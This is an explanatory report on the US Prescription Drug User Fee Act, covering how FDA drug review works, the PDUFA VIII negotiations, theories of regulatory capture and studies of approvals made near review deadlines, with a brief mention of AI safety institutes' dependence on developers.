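# Industry fees and regulatory capture in drug review, and the parallel with AI safety institutes

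## How drug companies came to pay for FDA review

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), a 1992 United States law, drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) part of the cost of reviewing their products. In return, the agency commits to deciding most applications by a set date. Congress has renewed the law every five years since. Supporters credit it with clearing a long backlog of unreviewed medicines. Critics say it could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gradually shifts regulation toward its own interests and away from the public's. A related question has arisen about AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, because they depend on developers for voluntary access to those models.

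### What an FDA review involves

No company may sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it. The company that applies for approval and pays the fee is called the sponsor. Before applying, it has usually tested the drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 trials mainly test for safe doses in a small number of volunteers, phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials, the largest, normally provide the main evidence that its benefits outweigh its harms. The sponsor runs and pays for these trials and sends the FDA the results, with details of the drug's chemistry and manufacture, in a new drug application. For vaccines, antibodies and other biological products, it instead files a biologics license application, which goes through much the same process. The FDA uses its fullest procedure for biologics and for new molecular entities, which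 are drugs whose active ingredient has never been approved in the United States.

The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research reviews most medicines, and its Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research reviews vaccines, blood products and gene therapies. A team of physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists checks the sponsor's analyses, often by reanalysing individual patients' data, while inspectors visit factories and trial sites. In difficult cases, the agency may ask an advisory committee of outside experts for an opinion, but it does not have to follow it.

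A senior official then signs either an approval letter or a complete response letter. An approval letter comes with the text of the drug's label, which may include a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest kind. In a complete response letter, the agency explains why it will not approve the application as it stands and, where possible, how the sponsor could fix the problems.

### The backlog and the bargain of 1992

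In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to approve a new drug application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017). Industry, consumer groups and the FDA agreed that this was too long. The agency had too few reviewers for the applications it received. Patients, especially those with AIDS, were pressing for faster access, and every month of waiting used up part of a drug's patent life.

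Drug companies had long opposed fees, fearing that Congress would take the money and cut the FDA's ordinary budget to match. They accepted fees in 1992 on the condition that the money would add to the agency's existing budget and that the FDA would commit to measurable targets. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first fee act required the FDA and industry representatives to agree on the goals that the fees would support.

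Review times fell. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the median approval time today at 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. It also says that other countries were first to approve 70% of new medicines in 1992, while the United States is now first for about 70%. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation lobbying for PDUFA's renewal, calls the change a direct result of PDUFA. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the fees from that of other reforms of the period, such as the accelerated approval route that the FDA opened in 1992 for drugs against serious diseases. Still, having more reviewers almost certainly shortened the queue.

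Because the authority to collect fees lapses every five years, each renewal has been an occasion to change the terms.

| Act | Fiscal years | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| PDUFA I | 1993–1997 | Fees on applications, factories and marketed products; goals of 12 months for standard drugs and 6 for priority drugs |
| PDUFA II | 1998–2002 | Standard goal shortened in stages from 12 months to 10 |
| PDUFA III | 2003–2007 | Fees may support safety work for up to three years after approval |
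| PDUFA IV | 2008–2012 | No time limit on safety work after approval |
| PDUFA V | 2013–2017 | For new molecular entities and biologics, the clock starts after a 60-day filing period |
| PDUFA VI | 2018–2022 | An annual programme fee in place of the factory and product fees; no fee on supplements |
| PDUFA VII | 2023–2027 | Targets for 352 hires, 228 of them at the biologics centre |
| PDUFA VIII (proposed) | 2028–2032 | Same review goals; a possible extension after a factory inspection; a discount for US trials |

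### What companies pay and what the money may buy

A company pays an application fee when it submits a drug for review. In fiscal year 1993 the fee was $100,000. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, it was about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data and half that for one without. Companies also pay an annual programme fee, about $442,000 in 2026, for each approved prescription product. Since 2017 the law has set a target of raising a fifth of the revenue from application fees and the rest from programme fees. Small companies can have the application fee waived for their first application, and drugs for rare diseases ("orphan" drugs) are normally exempt from it.

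Drug companies owe the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Congress sets the total fee revenue by a formula, with adjustments for inflation and workload, and the FDA divides that total among the applications and products it expects. Approving one more drug therefore adds little to the agency's income, because it mostly spreads the same total over more products. This matters for arguments about capture because it means the FDA depends far more on the industry as a whole, and on the renewal of the law, than on the goodwill of any single sponsor.

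The fees add to the money that Congress appropriates from general taxation and may not replace it. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization*, a law firm's briefing, describes the intention as "supplementing – not supplanting" public funds. Congress enforces this rule through legal triggers, which let the FDA collect and spend the fees only while its appropriations, and its own spending from them on drug review, stay above a floor based on the 1997 level and adjusted since. The floor prevents Congress from simply replacing tax money with fees, but it does not require appropriations to grow as fast as the fees, so the industry's share could rise every year without breaking the rule.

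That share depends on which budget is counted. According to FDA fact sheets from the early 2020s, fees of all kinds paid for about 65% of the agency's human drugs programme, which also covers generic medicines, and about 46% of the agency's total budget. The FDA also oversees food, cosmetics and animal feed, mostly at public expense, while fees cover all of its tobacco programme. The claims that industry pays for "half the FDA" and for "two-thirds of drug review" may therefore both be right, but the larger figure is the one that applies to the people who judge new medicines.

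At first the FDA could spend the fees only on work leading up to a decision, so the search for harms in drugs already on sale had to be funded from its ordinary budget. PDUFA III allowed the agency to spend fees on this work for up to three years after a drug's approval. PDUFA IV removed that limit in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because of heart attacks and strokes. The fees now generally cover the full life of a drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*. For example, they help pay for Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and health records for signs of harm. Extending the fees to safety monitoring corrected an imbalance in the original arrangement, but it also made that monitoring part of the FDA's negotiations with industry, along with review times.

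### How the review clock runs

The review goals attached to the fees are set in a commitment letter, which the FDA negotiates with industry. The current letter, for PDUFA VII, is *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. In it, the FDA commits to reviewing 90% of standard drug applications within 10 months and 90% of priority drug applications within 6 months. A priority drug is one that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The last day allowed for reviewing an application is called its goal date.

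For new molecular entities and new biologics, the agency first has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. The 10-month period for a standard review, or 6-month period for a priority review, starts after those 60 days. A standard review therefore takes up to 12 months from submission, and a priority review up to 8. The Chamber of Commerce cites the same figures as median approval times, which suggests that decisions tend to come around the deadline.

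The PDUFA VII letter also fixes much of what happens in between:

- The sponsor and the review team normally meet at least two months before submission, to agree what a complete application will contain.
- By day 74 the FDA writes to the sponsor with any problems it has found so far and a planned timetable.
- Around the middle of the review, FDA staff telephone the sponsor with significant issues, major safety concerns and their preliminary thinking.
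- If there is an advisory committee meeting, the agency aims to hold it at least two months before the goal date, or six weeks for a priority drug.
- Late in the cycle the two sides meet again. The FDA intends its reviewers to have finished their main reviews by then.

The FDA may extend the goal date by three months, once per review cycle, if the sponsor submits a major amendment, such as the report of a new safety study. Except in rare circumstances, it is supposed to do so only if the new material could resolve the outstanding problems and lead to approval in the current cycle. It may also add three months if it discovers a factory that the sponsor failed to list. It can't extend the date simply because a question has turned out to be hard. Reviewers who have doubts but no new data must settle them in the time left, refuse approval for now, or miss the goal date.

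When the FDA misses a goal date, the review continues, the drug stays off the market, and the agency counts the application as overdue in its annual report to Congress. It owes the sponsor no refund. The pressure to be punctual comes instead from sponsors and investors waiting for the decision, from members of Congress, and from the agency's knowledge that it will soon have to ask for the fees again. Statistical studies are needed to determine whether such pressure leads reviewers to approve drugs that later prove less safe.

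The FDA can meet the goal without approving the drug. The PDUFA VII letter defines "review and act on" as issuing a complete action letter, so a refusal with reasons counts as much as an approval. Steven Grossman, a policy consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, said the fee "does not buy yes". A sponsor that receives a complete response letter can answer it and resubmit, which starts a new review period, with a goal of two months for minor matters or six for larger ones. Preliminary data in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 show that the agency approved in the first cycle 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard ones filed in fiscal year 2024.

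The FDA has a strong record of reviewing drugs on time. Of the applications it received in fiscal year 2024, it acted on time on 38 of 40 priority new molecular entities and biologics, and on 27 of the 29 standard ones that had come due. It met all ten of its review goals for that year, but only 25 of its 32 procedural goals, which cover tasks such as scheduling meetings with sponsors and answering their questions. An understaffed agency would be expected to protect its closely watched review deadlines and let meetings slip. These figures are consistent with a staff shortage but don't prove one.

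### The staff cuts of 2025

The fees are meant to pay for staff, and under PDUFA VII the FDA planned 210 targeted hires in the first year alone. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 full-time posts. The department promised that the cuts would not affect drug reviewers or inspectors, but reviewers rely on project managers, policy staff and other colleagues whom the promise did not cover. Under the triggers, the FDA could also lose the right to use the fees if it spent too little public money on drug review.

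Figures to the end of September 2025 show no collapse in the FDA's punctuality. The agency was then meeting eight of its ten review goals for applications received in fiscal year 2025, and it fell below 90% in the other two categories because of a single late decision in each. It is too early to read much into this, because the agency had decided only 4 of the year's 30 standard applications for new molecular entities and biologics. On-time rates also don't measure whether tired or inexperienced reviewers checked applications less closely.

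Staffing then became an issue in the talks on the next set of fees. In February, Gingery (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that industry wanted a funding formula reflecting the FDA's "realistic ability to hire staff". According to the minutes of a 20 April meeting (FDA, 2026), the agency promised quarterly public updates on hiring and specific reports on restaffing the PDUFA programme. Patient and consumer groups at the meeting doubted that the agency could take on new tasks without enough staff.

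### Who negotiates the commitment letter

The talks over PDUFA VIII show how the regulator and the companies set the terms. Congress requires the FDA to consult a range of outside parties, and in a spring notice the FDA (2025) invited patient and consumer groups, health professionals and academic experts to a series of consultation meetings. The agency opened the process with a public meeting on 14 July 2025. It began negotiating on 4 November, with industry alone, in a steering committee and five working groups on premarket review, safety after approval, manufacturing, finance and non-prescription drugs.

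The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* web page, which logs the sessions, lists 57 meetings with industry between 4 November 2025 and 9 January 2026. It lists three with the other stakeholders. These counts somewhat exaggerate the difference in access, since working groups met in parallel on narrow technical subjects, but the two kinds of meeting also differed in purpose. In the industry sessions, the FDA and industry wrote the text. In late February, for instance, FDA officials presented draft wording, industry proposed revisions to a passage on trial protocols, and the agency left to prepare its answer. The stakeholder meetings consisted of presentations, questions and comments.

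The FDA (2026) minutes for the closing session on 15 May 2026 list eight agency officials and fourteen industry representatives. The industry side came from three trade associations: the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) and the Consumer Healthcare Products Association. It included employees of Pfizer, Eli Lilly, Amgen, Vertex, Kenvue and Haleon. The agency officials included Mary Thanh Hai, director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, who was thus negotiating her office's targets and resources with companies whose products it reviews.

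The FDA also sought terms of its own. In an early session, its negotiators asked for meeting goals that took reviewers' workload into account. The hardest dispute was over the agency's proposal for "America First" discounts, meant to draw clinical trials to the United States. A second article by Gingery (2026), also headed *PDUFA VIII*, described an impasse over the proposal on 19 March. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that the parties had made significant progress by 8 April.

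Patient and consumer groups had other concerns. Before the talks, Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy organisation, had urged the FDA to ask Congress for authority to order recalls of prescription and over-the-counter drugs, and for money to ensure that phase 3 trials reflect the make-up of the US population. At the April meeting, where the FDA presented a nearly final agreement, participants worried that the emphasis on speed and efficiency might overshadow safety. They objected that the agreement included no measure of public health outcomes to show whether the fees were making drugs safer as well as available sooner. Several criticised the exclusion of independent researchers from planned technical meetings between the FDA and industry about Sentinel, which monitors drugs already on the market. The FDA replied that the changes were mostly refinements of existing practice and would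 not compromise its standards.

The same groups learned on 20 May that the negotiations had closed five days earlier. They asked whether the FDA would publish the proposed changes to the statute along with the commitment letter. The FDA (2026) agreed to consider doing so but noted that it would depart from past practice. The request was practical because the fee rules are in the statute. The package sent to Congress in 2022 included the commitment letter, the proposed statutory language, and a marked-up copy of existing law (Congressional Record, 2022).

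### What PDUFA VIII would change

The FDA released the proposed letter on 13 August 2026, published a formal notice the next day, held a public meeting on 16 September and took written comments until 16 October. The meeting's agenda, the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2026), scheduled negotiators from the agency and the trade associations to present the premarket proposals together. The 10- and 6-month review goals remain, and BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026) lists the review timelines among the terms the agreement retains.

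The main change to review deadlines concerns factories. Poor conditions at a manufacturing site can lead to a complete response letter even when the clinical evidence is good. *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes a new procedure in which the FDA, after inspecting a site, would tell the sponsor if the findings might block approval. The sponsor could then ask for a meeting to discuss its repairs, and the agency could extend the goal date once, by three months. This would give inspectors and sponsors more time, so the agency would not have to choose between refusing a drug and rushing its approval. However, it keeps the existing principle that extra time is for clearing obstacles to approval. A planned outside assessment of first-cycle reviews has a similar slant, since its stated aim is to find ways to reduce avoidable refusals, missed goal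 dates and extensions.

The fee changes are not in the letter and need legislation. A sponsor would pay half the application fee if its application included data from at least one phase 1 trial anchored in the United States and begun after 1 October 2027. At the 2026 rate, that would save it about $2.3 million. Since the FDA calculates its rates from a revenue target, other companies would have to make up the difference unless Congress lowered the target. Only US-based companies would qualify for the small-business waiver.

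At present, a sponsor can win approval of an orphan drug for a rare disease without paying the application fee, and later add a common disease through a supplement, which is also free. The proposal would close this gap by setting the fee for the first such supplement at half the full application fee.

Congress has the final say on the agreement. According to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, the FDA is due to send it the letter and recommendations by 15 January 2027, so legislators did not yet have a final package to vote on in mid-October 2026, when the comment period was just ending. Some had begun to set out what they wanted, including Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate health committee, who published a report on reforming the FDA in February 2026. Congress can still change the agreement's language (Holland & Knight, 2026), but it has much less freedom to reject the agreement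 altogether. If no new law is in force when PDUFA VII expires on 30 September 2027, the FDA loses its authority to collect the fees that pay many of its reviewers, so Washington treats the renewal as a bill that must pass.

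## Theories of why dependence would or would not weaken scrutiny

Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have studied whether agencies come to serve the industries they oversee. Some of their theories imply that an agency partly funded by drug companies' fees would review those companies' products less strictly. Others imply that it would stay strict, or even be too strict, because approving an unsafe drug could damage the agency more than disappointing a drug company could.

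### Regulation as something an industry acquires

The most influential account is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He treated regulation as a good that industries demand and politicians supply. A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out its competitors, hold back substitutes for its products or fix its prices. In return, the industry offers a political party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses too little to justify learning about the policy and fighting it.

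Stigler's main examples concerned barriers to entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, US states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many trucks, roads were good, and the average rail journey was long, so that railroads had less to fear from trucks. He concluded that preaching to regulators who favoured an industry was pointless, and that reformers would have to change the agency's political support and stop rewarding its members for their services to the industry.

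*George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although it has become the standard reference for the idea. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in the online magazine ProMarket criticises his central claim as too sweeping. The theory also fits the user-fee debate awkwardly. On Stigler's reasoning, large drug companies would want a strict FDA, because expensive trials keep small rivals out, whereas critics of the fees fear that companies will get a lax one.

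In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms make regulation weaker or cheaper to comply with than the public interest requires. They argue that most of the recent complaints about capture are about this kind.

Later economists modelled how influence works, and Dal Bó (2006) reviews several classes of these models in *Regulatory Capture*. In one, which builds on work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, a legislature relies on an agency to discover facts about a firm that the legislature cannot observe. The agency can then keep quiet about what it finds in exchange for a favour. Other models cover agencies that answer to several masters, future jobs for regulators, firms that lobby by supplying information, and threats. In the models of threats, a regulator who would like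 to serve the public gives way even without a bribe, because the industry could retaliate politically or in court. In the FDA's case, the obvious threat would be for the industry to withhold support when the fee law comes up for renewal.

### What it takes to show capture

Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose capture too easily. They define it as the consistent or repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore provide:

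- an account of what the public interest required, specific enough for others to show that it is wrong;
- evidence that policy moved away from that and towards the industry's interest;
- evidence that the industry deliberately pursued the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

On this test, the fact that an industry benefits from a policy does not prove capture. The industry could benefit by coincidence, through a regulator's mistake, or because the policy also serves the public. Evidence that someone in the industry hoped for influence does not prove capture either. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it could be "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have often cited his letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss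 reply that the letter records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter and is not direct evidence of what the commission did.

Engstrom (2013) criticizes the test, doubting that a claim of capture can rest on the public interest, since advocates can present almost any policy as serving it. Philip Wallach, reviewing the book in The New Rambler (*What Is Regulatory Capture?*), calls the definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss concede that the evidence falls short even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American case they consider closest to meeting the test.

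In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the laws Congress has passed. This only partly works for the FDA, because Congress requires companies to show that their drugs are safe and effective but also endorsed faster decisions when it passed PDUFA. If the FDA speeds up as Congress wished and makes more mistakes as a result, the fault may lie in the law. Carpenter took a similar view in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), where he declined to blame a single culprit and traced the problem to legislation that tries to balance safety against speed.

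Whether dependence weakens scrutiny is a separate question from whether industry has captured the regulator. A deadline could lead to unsafe approvals even if legislators had set it solely to help patients.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely, and weak when industry influence reduces the regulation's benefit but the public still gains from having it. The argument over user fees is almost entirely about weak capture, since few critics of the FDA would prefer to have drugs sold without review. In *Corrosive Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) describe a gatekeeper like the FDA as a plausible case for capture at first sight, because the industry it oversees is large and powerful. But the studies in their book covered agencies from the FDA to the Department of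 Transportation, and found that in all of them capture was far from complete.

Dependence on industry could affect a reviewer's judgement through money, deadlines, information or careers. Each of these would leave a different pattern in the record, but each pattern could also have a more innocent cause.

### Money

Since the application fee does not depend on approval, the more plausible worry is that the agency's leaders avoid policies that would harm the next round of negotiations with the industry. *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached*, by the government watchdog group POGO, argues that these negotiations give companies extraordinary influence over the agency that regulates them. It quotes Carpenter as calling the system "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda".

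If dependence on fees weakens scrutiny, standards should loosen as the industry's share of the budget grows, and they should loosen more in fee-funded programmes than in tax-funded ones. The rival explanation is that fees pay for more reviewers, and that more reviewers work faster whatever the source of the money. Both explanations fit the shorter reviews after 1992. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare fees with an equal amount of tax money, or show that the quality of decisions fell along with review times.

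Politicians can also threaten the budget of a tax-funded agency. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) disputes the idea that fees offer some protection from this. The FDA stops collecting user fees during government shutdowns, so on this view it suffers from both industry influence and political dysfunction. That makes a lenient decision harder to interpret, because it could reflect pressure from a company, the White House or Congress.

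Companies also depend on the FDA. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA*, Carpenter notes that companies sometimes abandon a promising compound in phase 2 because they expect the agency to reject it. A company that needs the FDA's consent for each new product has good reason not to antagonise it, which limits how much pressure the company can put on the agency.

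### Deadlines

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, define a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. They argue that the penalty strongly influences an agency because everyone can see that a decision is late and Congress can soon cut the agency's resources, whereas the damage from a hasty decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. An agency that wants to avoid both may therefore sacrifice some accuracy to be on time. The review could suffer mainly at the end, when staff should be settling the wording of the label and the plans for managing the drug's risks.

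If this account is right, approvals should be more common just before the goal date than in the periods on either side, or at the same point in reviews that had no deadline. Drugs approved just before the date should also have more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts later. Carpenter and colleagues reported both patterns at the FDA.

The main rival explanation is that difficult applications take longer, so they more often reach the deadline, and that they also tend to involve riskier drugs. Approvals near the deadline would then have worse safety records even if the deadline had never changed a decision. Comparing these approvals with drugs that took equally long to review before 1992, when reviews had no goal date, helps separate the two explanations.

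### Information

FDA reviewers can check a sponsor's analyses, but they can't easily find out what its trials didn't measure. A sponsor might choose a weak comparison treatment, follow patients too briefly to detect a harm that develops slowly, or describe an ambiguous result as favorably as possible.

Frequent contact may also lead regulators to absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing, until they find it hard to think about a problem in any other way. Carpenter and Moss discuss this as "cultural capture", a term from the legal scholar James Kwak. They would count it as capture only if firms had set out to shape regulators' thinking for private gain and the public had suffered.

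If this channel matters, independent studies should overturn the FDA's conclusions more often when the agency had only the sponsor's evidence, and review teams that met a sponsor more often should be more lenient towards weak applications.

However, meetings could also raise approval rates without weakening scrutiny. The sponsor usually knows more about its drug than anyone else. A reviewer who points out a flaw early gives the sponsor time to run another analysis or repair a factory. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* similarly argues that industry influence on rule-making can go together with better rules. To distinguish help from persuasion, a researcher would need to know whether the applications improved or the reviewers lowered their standards.

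The FDA has depended on companies' trials since 1962, when Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked, thirty years before PDUFA introduced user fees. The fee agreements may have deepened this dependence by promising sponsors more meetings, but full tax funding would not remove it unless the government also paid for the trials.

### Careers

According to the leniency hypothesis, a reviewer who hopes to work for a drug company may avoid offending future employers. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show why a firm might prefer to offer a job instead of a bribe. A bribe has to be secret, but hiring is visible, so a firm that hires lenient former regulators shows those still in office that it rewards leniency, without needing an explicit deal.

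The human-capital hypothesis predicts the opposite. Companies hire former reviewers for their knowledge of trial design, statistics and the agency's requirements, which reviewers can best show by finding problems that others have missed. The prospect of an industry job would therefore encourage careful and even strict work. It would also help the FDA recruit able people on government pay.

Both hypotheses are therefore compatible with many reviewers moving to industry. If the leniency hypothesis is right, reviewers who later left for companies should have been easier on sponsors than colleagues who stayed were, especially on their future employers and shortly before leaving. If the human-capital hypothesis is right, they should have been at least as strict as those colleagues, especially on technically difficult applications.

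A finding that officials who later joined companies had been lenient would not by itself show that the job offer influenced their decisions, because people who already sympathise with companies may be more likely to join them. The same person may also respond to both incentives, building a reputation for rigour early on and becoming more accommodating once a particular job is in sight.

Which hypothesis one accepts affects policy. Banning regulators from taking industry jobs would remove the temptation to be lenient, but also the reward for expertise. De Chiara and Schwarz find that it is usually more efficient to allow such jobs, on conditions that depend on what the regulator reported, than to ban them.

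### An agency that guards its reputation

Carpenter's theory, the main alternative to capture theory, starts from the idea that the FDA's most valuable asset is its reputation for protecting the public. The agency earned much of that reputation by refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries, and Congress widened the agency's powers in 1962. The reputation brings public support and wider authority, protects the agency from political attack and helps it recruit. A drug that turns out to be dangerous damages that reputation, and a recall does not restore it, because the public concludes that the agency should never have approved the drug.

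Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, turned this idea into a model of when a regulator stops reviewing and approves. The harm that the agency has observed by time t is X(t) = μt + σz(t), where μ is the drug's true danger, σ is the amount of noise in the trials and z(t) is random variation that averages zero. If s is the variance of the agency's initial belief about μ, its uncertainty at time t is

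S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²),

which shrinks as evidence accumulates. The agency approves when its estimate of the danger falls to a certain barrier. The barrier is strict at first, since more time could still teach the agency a lot. It later rises towards δA, where A is the political payoff from approval and δ is the rate at which the agency discounts the future. A cautious agency therefore does not approve a drug as soon as the expected benefit exceeds the expected danger. It waits longer, because an approval is hard to take back and time brings information.

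Carpenter's model also explains why earlier studies found that larger companies, and those with more applications, won approval faster. Even a neutral regulator would approve their drugs sooner, because it knows more about companies that have applied often and has less to learn by waiting. Up to a point, the advantage holds even for a familiar company with a worse safety record than average. The first drugs for a disease also get quicker approval, because patients with no treatment press hardest for one. Stigler's followers would instead infer from the earlier studies that the favoured companies had captured the agency. Researchers can distinguish the two theories by accounting for how many applications a company has submitted before. If familiarity is the cause, most or all of the advantage of size should then disappear.

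Fear for its reputation gives the FDA a reason to resist the companies that fund it. That reason is stronger when people could trace the harm back to the approval. Thalidomide's injuries were easier to trace because they were rare and striking. A drug that slightly raises the number of heart attacks, which are common anyway, could kill more people before anyone noticed. Patients waiting for a treatment may also admire speed, so an agency could protect its reputation with them by approving drugs sooner.

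### The case that delay is the greater danger

Supporters of user fees argue that a slow, underfunded agency is the greater danger to patients. If an effective drug waits two extra years for a decision, some patients who could have taken it suffer or die. At the FDA's pace in the late 1980s, the loss could be large for a drug that treated a fatal disease.

*Drug Kingpin*, a critical review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Carpenter's book *Reputation and Power*, adds that the regulator's own incentives favour delay. Approving a harmful drug and holding back a good one both hurt the public, but they have very different consequences for the official responsible. The victims of a harmful drug are known and may testify before Congress, whereas the people whom an unapproved drug would have saved are hard to identify. A reputation-conscious agency would then be too cautious by default,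 and a deadline would partly correct the bias.

Carpenter and colleagues accept part of this argument. They point out that Congress may slow a slow agency further by cutting its budget, because the agency then loses staff it needs. They also allow that deadlines could be worth some extra harm if they speed decisions and reduce uncertainty enough.

The size of that benefit depends on the drug. Delay does great harm when a new medicine is the first to work against a deadly disease, and little when several similar ones are already on sale. The argument also supports funding drug review more strongly than it supports having industry fund it, since Congress could pay for the same reviewers out of taxes. Supporters of the fees can reply that Congress failed to do so before 1992.

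### An illustration of the trade-off

A hypothetical example shows how these pressures could change a decision. A regulator has reached the goal date and must either approve a drug now or study it for two more months. Let p be the chance that the extra study would reveal a serious fault, and L the harm to patients if the regulator approves the drug without finding the fault. The regulator weights this later harm by w, where 1 means that it counts in full. Waiting harms patients by d, and the regulator faces a penalty k for missing the goal.

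Approving now has an expected cost of p × w × L, and waiting costs d + k. The regulator approves if the first is smaller, which means if

p < (d + k) / (wL).

Suppose that d is 1 and L is 40, so that the fault would do forty times as much harm as the delay.

| Regulator's situation | k | w | Approves if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, later harm counts in full | 0 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Penalty for lateness | 1 | 1 | 5% |
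| Penalty, and later harm counts half | 1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| No penalty, later harm counts double | 0 | 2 | 1.25% |
| Penalty, and later harm counts double | 1 | 2 | 2.5% |

The 2.5% threshold is best for patients because it takes account of all the harm to them and nothing else. If a drug has a 4% chance of a hidden fault, approving it now would cause patients an average loss of 1.6 (4% of 40), while delay would cause a loss of 1, so the regulator should wait. A penalty of 1 raises the regulator's own loss from waiting to 2, which is more than 1.6, so it approves the drug. If it also discounts harm that will appear only after its leaders have left office, it will approve drugs with a risk of up to 10%.

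The last two rows represent an agency that fears scandal and counts later harm double. Without a deadline, it holds back drugs that patients would be better off having now. The same penalty that made a balanced regulator careless brings this agency back to the right threshold. Critics and defenders of deadlines could therefore agree on how a deadline works but disagree about its value, because they disagree about how cautious the FDA would be without one.

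In the example, money and deadlines mainly affect k. The hope of an industry job could lower w, and concern for reputation could raise it. Information affects the decision by distorting the regulator's estimate of p. If the sponsor's data make a 12% risk look like 2%, even a regulator with perfect incentives will approve too soon. Extra staff would reduce p itself, because they would find more faults before the goal date.

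The example is simplified. It treats the FDA as a single person, although reviewers who find a problem may not be the officials who answer to Congress. It assumes the full harm occurs if the review misses the fault, although a later warning or withdrawal could limit that harm. Sponsors in the example do not respond to the threshold, but real sponsors might submit weaker evidence if they expected leniency. The regulator has only two choices, but the FDA can also avoid the penalty by refusing the drug, which may delay a good drug by much more than two months. A deadline could therefore produce hasty refusals as well as hasty approvals, and a study of only approved drugs would miss the refusals.

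## Statistical studies of approvals made near the deadline

Since 2008, several teams have studied hundreds of drugs to see whether those the FDA approves just before a goal date later have more safety problems than the rest. University researchers have mostly found that they do, while FDA economists have found no reliable difference. They disagree partly because serious problems are rare, so the result can depend on how researchers classify a handful of drugs.

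The researchers mainly used market withdrawals for safety reasons and boxed warnings that the FDA added after approval as signs that a review had gone wrong. Both signs are imperfect, because some harms are too rare to show up in a trial of a few thousand patients, and even a perfect review would miss them. But such harms should be about equally common among drugs approved in any month, so an excess of withdrawals or warnings among drugs approved near the deadline would need another explanation.

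### The 2008 study

Daniel Carpenter, whose theory of the FDA's reputation predicts caution, carried out the first of these studies with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), they examined 313 new molecular entities that companies submitted from 1993 to 2004. The FDA approved 97 of them in the last two months before the goal date, and was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in those two months as at other times.

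The study reported later problems as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of drugs that had it divided by the number that did not. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds ratio was 5.5 for safety-based withdrawal (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 for a later boxed warning (1.2 to 20.5). A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Both intervals lie above 1, so chance alone was an unlikely explanation, but they are so wide that the increase in risk could have been slight or very large.

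The authors checked whether riskier drugs, which may take longer to review, could explain their result. If so, long reviews should predict safety problems whether or not they ended near a goal date. In the 2008 data, review length did not predict safety problems. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a longer review may involve a riskier drug and also find more of its faults, and the two effects could cancel out.

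The comparison group also mixed drugs that the FDA approved early with drugs that it approved long after the goal date, some of which it had first refused. A sponsor may have to supply more evidence after a refusal, so some of the difference between the groups could reflect the benefit of a second review. That would still be a reason to worry about approving doubtful drugs on the first attempt, but it would not show that reviewers worked carelessly in the last two months.

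### How much depended on a few drugs

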